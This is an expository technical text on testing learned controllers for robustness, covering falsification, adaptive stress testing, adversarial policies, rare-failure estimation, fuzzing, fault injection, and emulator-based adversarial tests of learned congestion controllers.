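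The number is an imperfect guide because it depends only on the worst moment of a run, so two runs that differ everywhere else can have the same value. It can also mix units. In an example from *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers Against Deviations in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), a simulated car must stay between two lines and below a speed limit. The value is the smaller of a distance in metres and a speed in metres per second, so changing the units can change which half of the requirement the search concentrates on.

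### The falsification loop

Falsification then becomes a minimisation problem:

1. Choose a set of conditions, such as a starting state and a sequence of gusts.
2. Simulate the closed loop under these conditions.
3. Compute the robustness value of the run.
4. Stop if the value is negative. Otherwise, pass it to an optimisation program, which proposes new conditions.

The optimiser needs only the values, so the loop works even if nobody can analyse the controller or simulator. CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm, is a common choice. It draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the candidates with the lowest values.

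### The smallest change that breaks a requirement

Almost any controller fails if the plant changes enough, so knowing that one fails when the mass triples is of little use to an engineer. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for the smallest change in plant parameters that causes a violation, that is, the δ closest to the nominal parameters δ₀ for which at least one run has a negative robustness value.

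Some argue that the nearest failure is the most valuable to find because small deviations are more likely in practice, so engineers should fix those failures first. The nearest failure also shows that the controller cannot tolerate every change of that size, which limits how robust anyone can claim it is. Both arguments depend on how the tester measures distance. A 10% error in mass and a 10% error in motor strength count as equally near if the tester scales them that way, even if one is far more common.

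The search has two layers. The upper layer proposes a parameter change, and the lower layer runs ordinary falsification with that change, looking for the starting state or disturbance that gives the lowest robustness value, and returns that value. A simpler single search that minimises the sum of the distance and the robustness value favours the wrong failures. For example, a severe failure at a distance of 0.3 with a value of −0.5 scores −0.2, while a marginal failure at a distance of 0.1 with a value of −0.01 scores 0.09, so the single search selects the more distant failure.

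Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on six simulated systems, with three attempts each and 10,000 simulations per attempt. They also tried adding a hint to the upper layer. The hint measures how similar the worst run under the changed parameters is to the worst run under the nominal ones, on the theory that learned policies are over-adapted to the nominal plant. The table gives the smallest distance, in normalised units, at which each method found a failure.

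| System | Single search | Two layers | Two layers with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | No failure found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car on a circle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Car on a straight track | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Tools could not run it | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

An unsuccessful search is weak evidence of tolerance. The single search found no failures of the lunar lander in 30,000 simulations, although the lander fails very close to its nominal parameters. A failure that a search finds refutes the claim of tolerance for the simulated system, and anyone can check it by repeating the run. Finding none may only mean that the optimiser searched the wrong region. The 3/n bound from the previous section doesn't apply, because the search did not draw its runs independently from a stated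 distribution. The distances in the table are only upper limits, because a better search might find nearer failures, as the search with the hint did in four of the six systems.

An earlier version of the study, *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, compared CMA-ES with random choice in the upper layer. Random choice often found more failures, but those from CMA-ES were usually closer to the nominal parameters. CMA-ES was also more reliable when failures were rare. For a conventional cruise controller with a small unsafe region, it found five failures in 300 parameter settings, while random choice found one in 300.

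The same study plotted the robustness value over the whole parameter range. For conventional controllers, the value often declined smoothly towards the unsafe region, while for learned ones it tended to drop abruptly. The study presents this as an observation that needs further work. If this pattern holds, learned controllers are harder to search for failures, because an abrupt drop gives the optimiser no slope to follow. Conventional controllers can have the same problem. On the cart-pole with a conventional controller, the value was flat and then fell suddenly, and CMA-ES did not clearly beat random choice.

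### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing measures plausibility by probability instead of distance. A simulator normally draws disturbances such as gusts or sensor errors at random from known distributions. In adaptive stress testing, the search chooses the disturbances itself and looks for the most likely sequence that ends in a failure. If p(xₜ) is the probability of disturbance xₜ at step t, it maximises

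log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T)

over all sequences that make the controller fail. A reinforcement-learning algorithm can carry out this search if its reward contains these terms and a penalty for runs that end without a failure.

Suppose four successive gusts each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, and a drone leaves its permitted band if they add up to 4 m/s. Either one gust of 4 m/s with three calm intervals or four gusts of 1 m/s would be enough. The log-probability falls by half the sum of the squared gust speeds, which is 8 for the single gust and 2 for the four weaker ones. The second sequence is therefore about 400 times (e⁶) as likely, so the search should return it.

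Researchers developed the method for ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. In that application, the search controls the uncertain parts of a simulated encounter, such as how the aircraft manoeuvre, and a failure is a near-collision. Unlike the proofs about the ACAS Xu networks, stress testing follows both aircraft through the encounter. It can reveal a series of advisories that are each reasonable but end in a near-collision, but it cannot prove that no such series exists.

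A likely failure is not always the controller's fault. Other researchers applied the method to a simulated car by controlling pedestrians and the noise in the car's sensors. Most of the collisions it found would have been the pedestrian's fault, according to *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden). The ranking of failures is also only as accurate as the assumed probabilities, which are easier to measure for sensor noise than for human behaviour.

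### Adversarial policies

An adversarial policy is a second learned controller, trained to make the controller being tested fail. It reacts to what the tested controller does, so it can cause failures from many starting states, whereas a fixed sequence of disturbances may cause failure from only one.

Kuutti and colleagues (2020) tested two networks that control a car on a simulated highway and are meant to keep it two seconds behind the car in front. One network had learned by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. An adversary, also trained, drove the lead car and earned more reward the closer the follower came. To keep its driving plausible, the researchers kept its speed within a set range and capped its braking at 6 m/s² and its acceleration at 2 m/s². They trained the adversary five times for each combination of network and speed range, with 2,500 episodes of up to five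 minutes each time.

| Speed range of the lead car | Collisions per training run, imitation | Collisions per training run, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s (as in the networks' own training) | 487 | 0 |
| 12–30 m/s | 800 | 0 |
| 17–35 m/s | 315 | 1.2 |
| 12–35 m/s | 644 | 2.0 |

In the adversarial tests, the imitation network had 11,227 collisions in total and the other network had 16. Both had previously completed ten hours of simulated driving without a collision, behind a lead car that performed hand-designed manoeuvres. The imitation network had looked safer in those earlier tests because its gap never fell below 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for the other network. The adversary exposed that the imitation network kept accelerating whenever the gap was longer than two seconds, even if the car in front was braking hard.

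However, the ten-hour test is a weak baseline. Kuutti and colleagues gave the adversary more than 8,000 simulated hours, and in the original speed range it needed an average of 563 episodes, or up to 47 hours of driving, to cause its first collision. A random test of the same length might also have found the fault. The number of collisions should not be read as a failure rate, because an adversary that has found one weakness keeps exploiting it.

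Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare a learned adversary with random tests in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*. They first attacked a simple walking policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal, in simulation, with horizontal pushes of up to 100 newtons. Four standard tests with random pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the adversary made the robot fall every time. The random trials show that random pushes rarely topple the robot, but the adversary times its pushes to the robot's movements. The researchers also asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the robot with a joystick. Each had five minutes, and three succeeded.

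The second target was a much more robust policy that a winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in underground environments. The adversary could change the steering commands, add errors of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its orientation, and apply forces of up to 15 newtons to its feet. None of these alone made the simulated robot fall, but any two together did.

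Shi and colleagues then repeated the attack on the real robot, using only the commands and the orientation errors. As in simulation, the robot lost its balance with errors of up to 3 degrees and withstood errors of up to 2 degrees. This agreement is good evidence that the weakness was not an artefact of the simulator, but it doesn't show how often the robot would fall in service. The robot's orientation estimate was off by almost 3 degrees at times during an ordinary indoor walk, so the attack's errors were realistic in size, but natural errors don't adapt to the robot's state to make it fall.

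The adversary's reward also has to be chosen carefully. Reversing the walking policy's reward did not produce falls, because a fall ended the run with a reward of zero and the adversary did better by keeping the robot upright and making it walk badly. Shi and colleagues instead penalised the adversary for every step the robot stayed up and rewarded it for tilting and shaking the body. The section on emulators describes an adversary that manipulates network conditions to test congestion controllers.

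### Keeping failures realistic

An unrestricted adversary often finds failures that reveal nothing about the controller being tested. *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lead car that is allowed to drive backwards on a highway. No cruise controller could avoid a collision with it.

Limits on size are the simplest remedy, but a sequence within those limits can still be implausible. Shi and colleagues' first adversaries switched the orientation error back and forth between its extremes, which real sensors do not do. The researchers therefore limited how fast the error could change and penalised large weights in the adversary's network, which made its output smoother.

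Qin and colleagues write the rules that restrict the adversary in signal temporal logic and rank them by priority. The adversary earns reward for making the tested car violate its requirement only if it follows every rule itself. If it breaks one, it receives a penalty that grows with the rule's priority, so it cannot gain by obeying a minor rule at the expense of a major one. Someone still has to write the right rules, and rules that are too strict would hide real failures.

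### Estimating rare failure rates

The number of attempts a search needs to find a failure does not show how often the controller fails in normal use. Uesato and colleagues worked on both finding failures and estimating their frequency for controllers that fail very rarely. One of their simulated humanoids fell about once in 110,000 runs. Plain random sampling would need more than 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a single fall, more than the humanoid's whole training.

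Rare failures provide almost no information to guide a search when, as in the work of Uesato and colleagues, each run is recorded only as a failure or a success. The researchers therefore used data from training, when earlier versions of the same controller had failed much more often. They trained a network on those runs to predict the probability f(x) of a failure from starting condition x. The prediction takes very little computation compared with a simulation. To find a failure, the program draws many starting conditions, runs only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the controller fails.

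| Task | Random sampling | Guided search | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: runs to find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid: runs to find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Car: runs to estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid: runs to estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The first two rows are medians over five controllers. For the humanoid, the search took about 6 minutes of computing, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours. The last two rows give the number of runs needed to estimate the true rate to within a factor of three with 95% probability.

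Estimating the rate requires a correction, because the guided program tests risky conditions more often than they occur. This technique is called importance sampling. The program draws a starting condition from the normal distribution and keeps it with probability √f(x), which gives the most precise estimate if f is exact. It then estimates the failure rate as

P = Z × average of C/√f(x)

where C is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise, and Z is the average of √f(x) over the normal distribution.

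Suppose 1% of starts are hard and fail 1% of the time, and the rest never fail, so the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A rough predictor assigns a failure risk of 0.01 to hard starts and 0.0001 to easy ones. The program keeps hard starts with probability 0.1 and easy ones with probability 0.01, so hard starts make up about 9% of the tests instead of 1%. Failures are then about nine times as common in the tests, but each counts as 0.109 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate still averages 1 in 10,000.

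In principle, errors in f affect only the precision of the estimate, provided f is never zero where failures can occur. But if f is close to zero for a start that can fail, the program will almost never test that start, and a limited test will usually underestimate the failure rate. The method therefore relies on earlier versions of the controller failing in similar ways to the final one. This assumption held well enough in both tasks, but training can remove old weaknesses and create new ones. A simpler method, which reran the starts that had caused failures during training, found no failures for one of the five humanoids.

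Uesato and colleagues suggest running random sampling alongside the guided method and, if random sampling finds several failures, using its estimate instead. This requires at most twice as much testing as random sampling alone. It does not help when failures are too rare for random sampling to find, which is also when a bad predictor does the most harm.

### Five fuzzers and random testing

Fuzzing means feeding a program many generated inputs, often made by slightly changing earlier ones. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, July 2026) compared five fuzzing methods for learned controllers with random testing. Each method had 12 hours per task on the same hardware, and the researchers repeated every experiment five times.

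The three tasks were MountainCar (a weak car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill), BipedalWalker (a two-legged robot on rough ground) and city driving in the CARLA simulator. In 1,000 random tests, the three controllers failed 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of the time.

To exclude impossible cases, the researchers reran each failed case with a second, independently trained policy and counted the failure only if the second policy succeeded. In random tests, the second policy never failed on the first two tasks and failed 2.5% of the time in CARLA. The check shows that a case is solvable, but not that it is realistic. It also discards any solvable case on which both policies fail, so it undercounts real weaknesses.

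Two failures counted as different if their starting conditions or trajectories differed. Thousands of failures can therefore have the same cause, so Kang and colleagues also grouped the failed trajectories into clusters of similar behaviour. The table gives the average number of failures, with the number of clusters in brackets.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (2) | 8,026 (15.8) | 157 (6.2) |
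| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (2) | 11,945 (13.0) | 291 (2.0) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (2) | 7,330 (16.4) | 195 (4.2) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (2) | 1,050 (2.0) | 188 (10.4) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (2) | 1,000 (2.0) | 140 (7.4) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (2) | 97 (2.0) | 77 (8.4) |

MDPFuzz found the most failures in every task. The version tested was simplified, because an earlier replication had found that simple heuristics often beat the original guidance. Random testing came second on the two easier tasks and was only 2% behind MDPFuzz on MountainCar. It benefited from its speed, completing about 445,000 tests on BipedalWalker while QDFuzz completed 132,000. Each QDFuzz test was three times as likely to reveal a failure (5.6% against 1.8%), so QDFuzz would be the better choice if each run were slow.

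In CARLA, the simulator takes up most of the time, and all methods completed about 2,000 tests. Better guidance therefore mattered more than speed, and random testing fell to fourth place. The CARLA results varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 55% of the mean for MDPFuzz and 68% for QDFuzz, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

Kang and colleagues conclude that there is an inherent trade-off between the number and the variety of failures found. Their CARLA results support this: MDPFuzz found the most failures, but they fell into only two clusters, while G-Model's fell into about ten. On BipedalWalker, however, the three methods that found the most failures also found by far the most varied ones, and random testing was close to the top. The starting conditions that led to failures hardly overlapped between methods, which favors combining several methods over choosing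 one.

Random testing did well here because the failures were common. If a controller fails in 1% of runs, random testing finds a failure about every hundred runs, so guided search helps little. But for the humanoid that fell once in 110,000 runs and the walking robot that survived 1,000 random trials, guided searches found failures that random testing missed at any practical number of runs. A few hundred random tests are therefore a sensible first step and help show whether a more elaborate search is worth running.

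### Faults in the software around the policy

All these searches assume that the controller receives valid numbers. In a real robot, the software for sensors, maps or motor drivers may send the policy an impossible value. If an altimeter reports "not a number", the hand-written drone rule computes a thrust that is also "not a number". A safety check that limits the thrust only when it is greater than the maximum would let this value through, because "not a number" never counts as greater than the maximum.

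Fault injection deliberately tests for such problems. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte et al., 2018) describes a tool called ASTAA that intercepts messages while the robot's software is running. For a period, it replaces one field with a value from a dictionary of exceptional values and leaves the rest of the message unchanged, which keeps the control loop closed. Sending a complete artificial message would often achieve little, because the software must first reach the right state and then needs continuous feedback.

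ASTAA checks for program crashes and for violations of safety rules, such as the rule that a robot must not move while its emergency stop is active. These rules matter because a vehicle that exceeds its speed limit near people can do more harm than one whose software stops. Over five years, Hutchison and colleagues used the tool to test 17 robots, vehicles and software libraries and found hundreds of bugs. One could make a robot arm collide with its own base, and another allowed an unmanned ground vehicle to exceed its speed limit.

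The reported bugs often depended on only a few values, so testing with a small dictionary of values can expose many of them. The walking robot, by contrast, fell only under a combination of well-timed disturbances. Fault injection and adversarial policies find different kinds of failure, and a test programme for a learned controller needs both.

### Retraining on the failures

Developers often add the failures they find to the training data. Kang and colleagues tested this on BipedalWalker. They retrained the controller separately on the failures from each method, mixed with nine times as much ordinary data, and then ran all six methods again. They also repeated the original 1,000 random tests, 16 of which the controller had failed before retraining.

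| Source of the failures | Change in failures found by the same method | Change in failures found by random testing | Failures in the 1,000 tests | Of these, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8% | −8% | 26 | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | −20% | −11% | 13 | 9 |
| QDFuzz | −42% | +15% | 19 | 15 |
| G-Model | −14% | +28% | 13 | 11 |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +48% | 17 | 13 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −12% | −18% | 16 | 14 |

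Retraining the controller on the failures found by one method made it more robust against that same method in five cases out of six. QDFuzz did best by this measure, but random testing found more failures after retraining on its data than before. Only the failures from SeqDivFuzz, which found by far the fewest, made the controller more robust against all six methods, with improvements from 2% to 80%. A developer who tests a retrained controller only with the method that found the failures can therefore mistake a worse controller for a better one.

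The last two columns show why an unchanged failure rate can be misleading. The controller failed 16 of the 1,000 tests both before and after retraining on failures from SeqDivFuzz. Retraining repaired 14 of the original failures, but the controller then failed 14 tests it had previously passed. An operator who had relied on it in those newly failing cases could no longer do so. Differences of a few failures in the total are too small to rank the methods.

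Shi and colleagues had better results with their walking robot. They continued the original training, with the usual random disturbances, and gave the policy a 5% chance of meeting the adversary instead. The retrained robot withstood orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and a newly trained adversary could not topple it. Its average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 metres per second on every terrain. However, the researchers did not report whether it now fell in situations it had previously handled.

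Testers need to search again after each repair, because the next weakness may be close to the last one. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues deliberately trained a policy without sideways pushes. The first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the robot resisted those pushes, but a second adversary toppled it by pushing it to the right. The robot became more resistant on both sides only after a second round of retraining.

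## Emulator tests of learned network controllers

A congestion controller decides how fast a computer sends data over a network. It is entirely software, so testers can run the same program in an emulator and on the Internet, and they can train an adversary against it without damaging hardware. Engineers have designed such controllers by hand for decades, so testers can compare learned controllers with strong hand-designed ones.

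### How fast a sender should send

The slowest link on a network path, the bottleneck, forwards packets at a limited rate and stores any excess in a buffer. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, but sending too fast fills the buffer, which delays every packet and eventually causes losses.

Suppose the bottleneck forwards one 1,500-byte packet per millisecond, or 12 megabits per second (Mbps), and the round trip for a packet and its acknowledgement takes 40 milliseconds when the buffer is empty. Forty packets in transit are then just enough to keep the link busy, a number called the path's bandwidth-delay product. With a congestion window of 20 packets, the sender uses half the link's capacity. With a window of 60, the extra 20 packets wait in the buffer, the round trip grows to 60 milliseconds, and the data arrive no faster. If the buffer holds only 30 packets, a window of 80 makes it overflow.

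The controller knows neither the link's rate nor the round-trip time of the empty path, and has to infer both from the timing of acknowledgements and from missing packets. TCP Cubic, the default in Linux, enlarges its window until packets go missing. TCP Vegas reacts to growing delay, and BBR estimates the bottleneck's rate and the shortest round-trip time and calculates its sending rate from them. These signals are ambiguous because a round trip of 60 milliseconds can result from 20 packets in the buffer or from a longer route, and a radio link can lose packets without congestion.

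Testers judge all learned network controllers by much the same measurements: utilisation (the share of the link's capacity that the sender uses), queuing delay, and how evenly competing senders share a link.

### What Mahimahi does to each packet

Many developers of learned congestion controllers use an emulator called Mahimahi. It gives the sender and the receiver separate network environments on one Linux computer and connects them through a chain of stages, as *Pantheon* (Yan, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes. In a typical chain, a packet passes through four steps:

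1. The sender's unmodified software hands a real packet to the emulated path.
2. A delay stage holds the packet for a fixed time.
3. A loss stage discards it with a set probability.
4. A link stage puts it in a queue, or discards it if the queue is full, and later releases it.

A trace file controls the last step. It lists the times when the link can send a packet, called packet delivery opportunities. For the link in the example, the file contains one entry per millisecond. If a cellular link slows to half that rate for a second, the entries for that second are two milliseconds apart. If the queue is empty at a listed time, that opportunity goes unused. Testers record a trace by keeping a real link saturated and noting when each packet arrives. They then replay it to test every controller under the same changes in capacity.

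The replayed capacity is the same whatever the controller does, although on a real path the controller's behavior can affect capacity. *Rattan* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some cellular networks allocate more bandwidth to longer and larger transfers. Standard Mahimahi's delay stage also adds a constant delay, so *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026), which searches for network conditions in which a controller performs badly, needed an extended version.

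Emulators run in real time, so small differences in timing change the result from run to run. Ahmed and colleagues found that this misleads a search for failures, because the worst observed result is usually partly due to chance, and the network condition that produced it looks milder when testers run it again. Their program therefore spends the last tenth of its time rerunning the 25 worst conditions, dropping the milder half after each round until at most five remain.

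### Judging an emulator by the controllers that run on it

Network researchers have often tried to improve emulators by modelling more effects in more detail. Yan and colleagues instead proposed judging an emulator by whether a set of congestion controllers performs on it as it does on the real path. They ran the controllers over real paths on several continents. For each path, a search program adjusted an emulator until the controllers' average throughput and 95th-percentile delay were as close as possible to the real values. The search took about two hours on 30 cloud machines.

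The emulator had only five parameters: the link rate, a constant propagation delay, the buffer size, a random loss rate, and a choice between regular and random intervals between deliveries. This brought throughput and delay within 17% of the real values on average. The error ranged from 12.7% on a wired path from California to Mexico to 25.1% on a cellular path in the opposite direction. For a wired path from Korea to China, Yan and colleagues added the parameters one at a time:

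| Parameters in the emulator | Average error |
|---|---|
| Link rate only | 212% |
| Propagation delay added | 190% |
| Buffer size added | 32% |
| Random loss added | 18% |

The fifth parameter mattered on a cellular path in Colombia, where random delivery times reduced the error from 23.7% to 13.0%.

These figures are direct measurements of the reality gap, which few fields have. Because the search fitted each emulator to the same controllers used to evaluate it, Yan and colleagues also left one controller out of the fitting and predicted its results. The error rose only to about 20%. They also trained a learned controller, Indigo, partly on the calibrated emulators. On the real paths they report, it did at least as well as a version trained without those emulators.

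The measure leaves out much of what a robustness test should cover. It compares averages, so it does not show how quickly a controller reacts to a change or how several senders divide the link. The five parameters stay constant during a run, while real paths change. On the path from Brazil to Colombia, for example, Vegas's throughput fell by 23% within two days. The tests covered only senders transmitting at full speed, and competing senders always used the same algorithm. A new learned controller may also fill the buffer in patterns that none of the reference controllers produced.

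An average error of 17% is larger than many of the differences that testers report between controllers. Errors that affect all controllers equally cancel out in a comparison, and the calibrated emulators roughly preserved the controllers' ranking. But a lead of a few per cent in an emulator could easily disappear on the real path.

Rattan, the emulator that Wang and colleagues built, makes it easier to add effects that the five parameters miss. Each effect is a separate module, called a cell, that receives packets and determines when to release them. Testers can link cells for bandwidth, delay, loss or a recorded trace, and write new ones. Rattan also warns testers if it handles packets too late for accurate results.

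Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with traffic policing, in which a mobile operator drops all packets above a customer's speed limit. Earlier researchers had emulated policing with a hardware switch and a constant delay. When Wang and colleagues repeated that approach, Cubic lost far more packets in short transfers than on the real mobile network, because Cubic ends its initial phase of rapid growth early when it detects a rising round-trip time, and with a constant delay this happened too late. With a variable delay, the emulated losses closely matched the real ones. The comparison covers only one kind of network, and the paper gives no overall error comparable to the 17%, but it does show that a seemingly unimportant effect can make an emulator wrong about a well-known controller.

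### An adversary that distorts the controller's inputs

Recorded traces seldom contain the conditions that are worst for a particular controller. *CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an adversarial policy against each controller, with Mahimahi as the test environment. It compares hand-designed controllers with two learned ones: Orca, which rescales Cubic's window, and Canopy, which adds a verifier to Orca's training. The link delay is fixed at 10 milliseconds, the buffer holds twice the bandwidth-delay product, and each result is an average over three runs.

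Chen and colleagues first gave the adversary the reverse of the reward used to train Orca and Canopy, which combines throughput, loss and delay. The adversary then mainly lengthened the queues of these two learned controllers, but lowered the utilisation of BBR and Vegas while shortening their queues. The results were not comparable, because any controller can shorten its queue by sending less. The adversary's final reward rises as utilisation falls, but includes a penalty whenever the recent queuing delay is below the controller's normal level. This ensures that a fall in utilisation can't be explained simply by a shorter queue.

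In the first set of tests, the adversary falsifies the shortest round-trip time, which all four tested controllers use. If this value is too low, BBR underestimates how many packets the path can hold and sends too little. The table shows the results on 14 simulated traces that the adversary had not trained on.

| Controller | Utilisation without errors | With errors up to 5% | With errors up to 50% | Queuing delay without errors |
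|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | 94.3% | 94.2% | 91.7% | 19.2 ms |
| Orca | 81.4% | 80.5% | 73.7% | 4.3 ms |
| Vegas | 70.9% | 70.8% | 60.3% | 2.9 ms |
| BBR | 81.5% | 76.9% | 66.8% | 6.0 ms |

Only BBR reacted noticeably to errors of up to 5%, a realistic level of measurement noise. With 50% errors, Canopy lost 3 percentage points, Orca 8, Vegas 11 and BBR 15. The two learned controllers, Canopy and Orca, also lost the least on three traces recorded on real cellular networks.

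Canopy's small loss may be due to its long queue. Its queuing delay is three to seven times that of the others, and a sender with a long queue can briefly send too little without leaving the link idle, because the link still has queued packets to transmit. This would make Canopy's utilisation hard to reduce even if its decisions were no better than the others'.

Chen and colleagues present these tests as a way to diagnose which signals a controller depends on. They do not claim that anyone could falsify those signals' values inside a real sender.

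### An adversary that controls the link

In the second set of tests, the adversary chooses the link's rate at each step, between 1 and 96 Mbps, and the controller receives correct measurements. Without further limits, the adversary alternated between the two extremes, which defeats any controller. Chen and colleagues therefore limited the average change per step to 48 Mbps over a window of recent steps.

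One adversary was trained against each of six controllers, and the worst trace from each adversary was kept. All six controllers then ran on all six traces. The table compares each controller's average utilisation on random traces, which obey the same limits, with its lowest utilisation on any of the six adversarial traces.

| Controller | Utilisation, random traces | Utilisation, worst trace | Loss in points | Queuing delay, random traces | Queuing delay, worst trace |
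|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | 89.7% | 82.7% | 7 | 17.1 ms | 17.8 ms |
| Orca | 95.6% | 83.5% | 12 | 12.7 ms | 22.4 ms |
| Vegas | 65.2% | 48.4% | 17 | 2.2 ms | 7.5 ms |
| Illinois | 98.7% | 80.3% | 18 | 15.4 ms | 15.7 ms |
| Cubic | 94.5% | 75.7% | 19 | 12.3 ms | 15.4 ms |
| LP | 85.6% | 56.0% | 30 | 6.8 ms | 10.4 ms |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learned controllers are more robust than hand-designed ones. On one adversarial trace, they found that Orca and Canopy adjusted their windows much more than the other controllers did. In the plotted examples, Orca's window followed the link's rate closely, while Cubic's followed it only loosely. Quick reactions may plausibly explain the smaller losses, but the evidence comes from a single trace.

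LP's large loss has a clearer cause. LP is designed for background transfers that give way to other traffic, so it backs off when delay rises. On the trace aimed at LP, the link's rate repeatedly climbs to a peak and falls again. A little more of the queue remains after each cycle, until the delay crosses LP's threshold and LP cuts its window sharply. It then grows the window so slowly that delay rises again before it has caught up. Orca used 93% of the link on the same trace. LP's backing off is partly intended, so its result is little evidence about hand-designed controllers in general.

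The learned controllers' advantage also depends on the measure. Canopy lost the fewest percentage points of utilisation, but Orca had higher utilisation in the worst case. Illinois lost 18 points largely because it started from almost 99%, and its worst result was within about three points of the learned controllers'. Vegas lost about a quarter of its normal utilisation, a larger share than Cubic or Illinois lost.

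Queuing delay is a more serious qualification. Canopy had the longest queues on all six adversarial traces, and Orca had the second longest on five and nearly tied for second on the sixth. On the trace aimed at Cubic, queuing delay averaged 79 milliseconds for Canopy and 72 for Orca, compared with 44 for Cubic. The extra delay would matter a good deal for a video call, though little for a large download. Chen and colleagues targeted utilisation because most TCP traffic is insensitive to such delays, and they name attacks on queuing delay as future work.

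The adversaries did not always find the worst conditions either. Cubic lost only 8 points on the trace aimed at it, less than the 10 points Orca lost on its own trace. Cubic lost 19 points on the trace aimed at Vegas, which also kept Cubic's queue above its normal level. The adversary trained against Cubic could therefore have found a trace at least as harmful, but did not. The adversaries trained against Orca and Canopy may also have missed worse traces, so all the losses in the table are lower limits on the worst-case loss.

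The limit on changes in the link's rate is also weak. Two rates drawn independently at random between 1 and 96 Mbps differ by about 32 Mbps on average, so a limit of 48 rules out little beyond constant jumping between extremes. The gradual rises and falls in the trace aimed at LP show that an adversary can do damage with smoother changes, but Chen and colleagues do not report how the ranking changes under a tighter limit. They also give no measure of the spread between their three runs, so differences of one or two points are hard to interpret.

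### Retraining Orca on adversarial traces

Chen and colleagues then continued training Orca, drawing an adversarial trace 20% of the time. Utilisation on the adversarial trace rose from 85.49% to 91.66%, and queuing delay fell from 61.5 to 57.8 milliseconds. On ordinary simulated traces, utilisation rose by one percentage point, but queuing delay worsened from 14.2 to 21.0 milliseconds.

The result depended strongly on the share of adversarial traces:

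| Share of adversarial traces | Utilisation, adversarial trace | Utilisation, random traces |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Orca) | 85.5% | 95.6% |
| 10% | 80.1% | 82.3% |
| 20% | 91.7% | 90.8% |
| 50% | 88.7% | 69.6% |
| 80% | 90.4% | 33.7% |
| 100% | 57.2% | 34.2% |

With a share of 10%, the retrained controller was worse on both kinds of trace. This irregular pattern suggests that chance in training explains some of the differences, and the researchers chose the 20% share from these same results. The paper is also inconsistent about how much retraining hurt performance. For the 20% share on random traces, this table gives 90.8%, while the main results give 94.7%.

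The paper does not say whether the test trace was among those used for retraining, and it reports no new adversary trained against the retrained controller. The rise to 91.66% shows that Orca can learn to handle a known difficult trace. Testing whether it can handle others would require a new search, as with the retrained walking robot.

### Several senders and changing delays

Earlier comparisons were much less favourable to learned controllers. A 2024 study by Giacomoni and Parisis found that these controllers use available bandwidth quickly but often share it unfairly and do worse when conditions change. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) extended this work. It compared three controllers trained by reinforcement learning (Orca, Sage and Astraea) and Vivace, which adjusts its rate by continual small experiments, with two hand-designed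 controllers, Cubic and the third version of BBR. The researchers ran 6,270 flows (single streams of data) over 404 hours on a different emulator, Mininet, and repeated each experiment at least five times.

The fairness tests ran two flows with the same controller over a 100 Mbps link, with buffers of 0.2, 1 and 4 times the bandwidth-delay product. With the middle buffer size, one Orca flow consistently took more than twice as much bandwidth as the other, while Cubic flows shared the link far more evenly. Astraea, whose reward includes fairness, shared the link well when round-trip times were within its training range of 10 to 140 milliseconds, but less fairly when both flows had round-trip times of 160 to 200 milliseconds. Sage became erratic with the smallest buffer, which was outside Sage's training range.

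Buffer size could reverse the outcome when a learned controller shared a link with Cubic. Orca took almost all the bandwidth when the buffer was smallest, but got almost none when the buffer was largest and Cubic had started first. BBR, a hand-designed controller, also shared the link very unevenly when the buffer was largest.

The emulator's settings can make a controller appear fair. Astraea's developers reported nearly perfect sharing, but Mazilu and colleagues could not reproduce it. The published configuration files turned on fair queuing, in which the emulated router itself divides the link evenly between flows. Mazilu and colleagues believe this explains the difference.

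In another experiment, a single flow ran for 300 seconds while the link's rate and base round-trip time changed at random every 10 seconds. Over 50 repetitions, Cubic made the best use of the link, with BBR close behind. All the learned controllers did much worse, and Astraea achieved less than half of what was possible.

In the example at the start of this section, if the route becomes longer and the empty path's round-trip time grows from 40 to 60 milliseconds, the sender needs 60 packets in transit to keep the link busy. A controller that still uses 40 milliseconds as its reference mistakes the extra 20 for queuing delay and may shrink its window to 40 packets, which uses only two thirds of the link. Orca, Sage and Astraea rely on the shortest round-trip time or the highest bandwidth observed so far, and none was trained with changing round-trip times.

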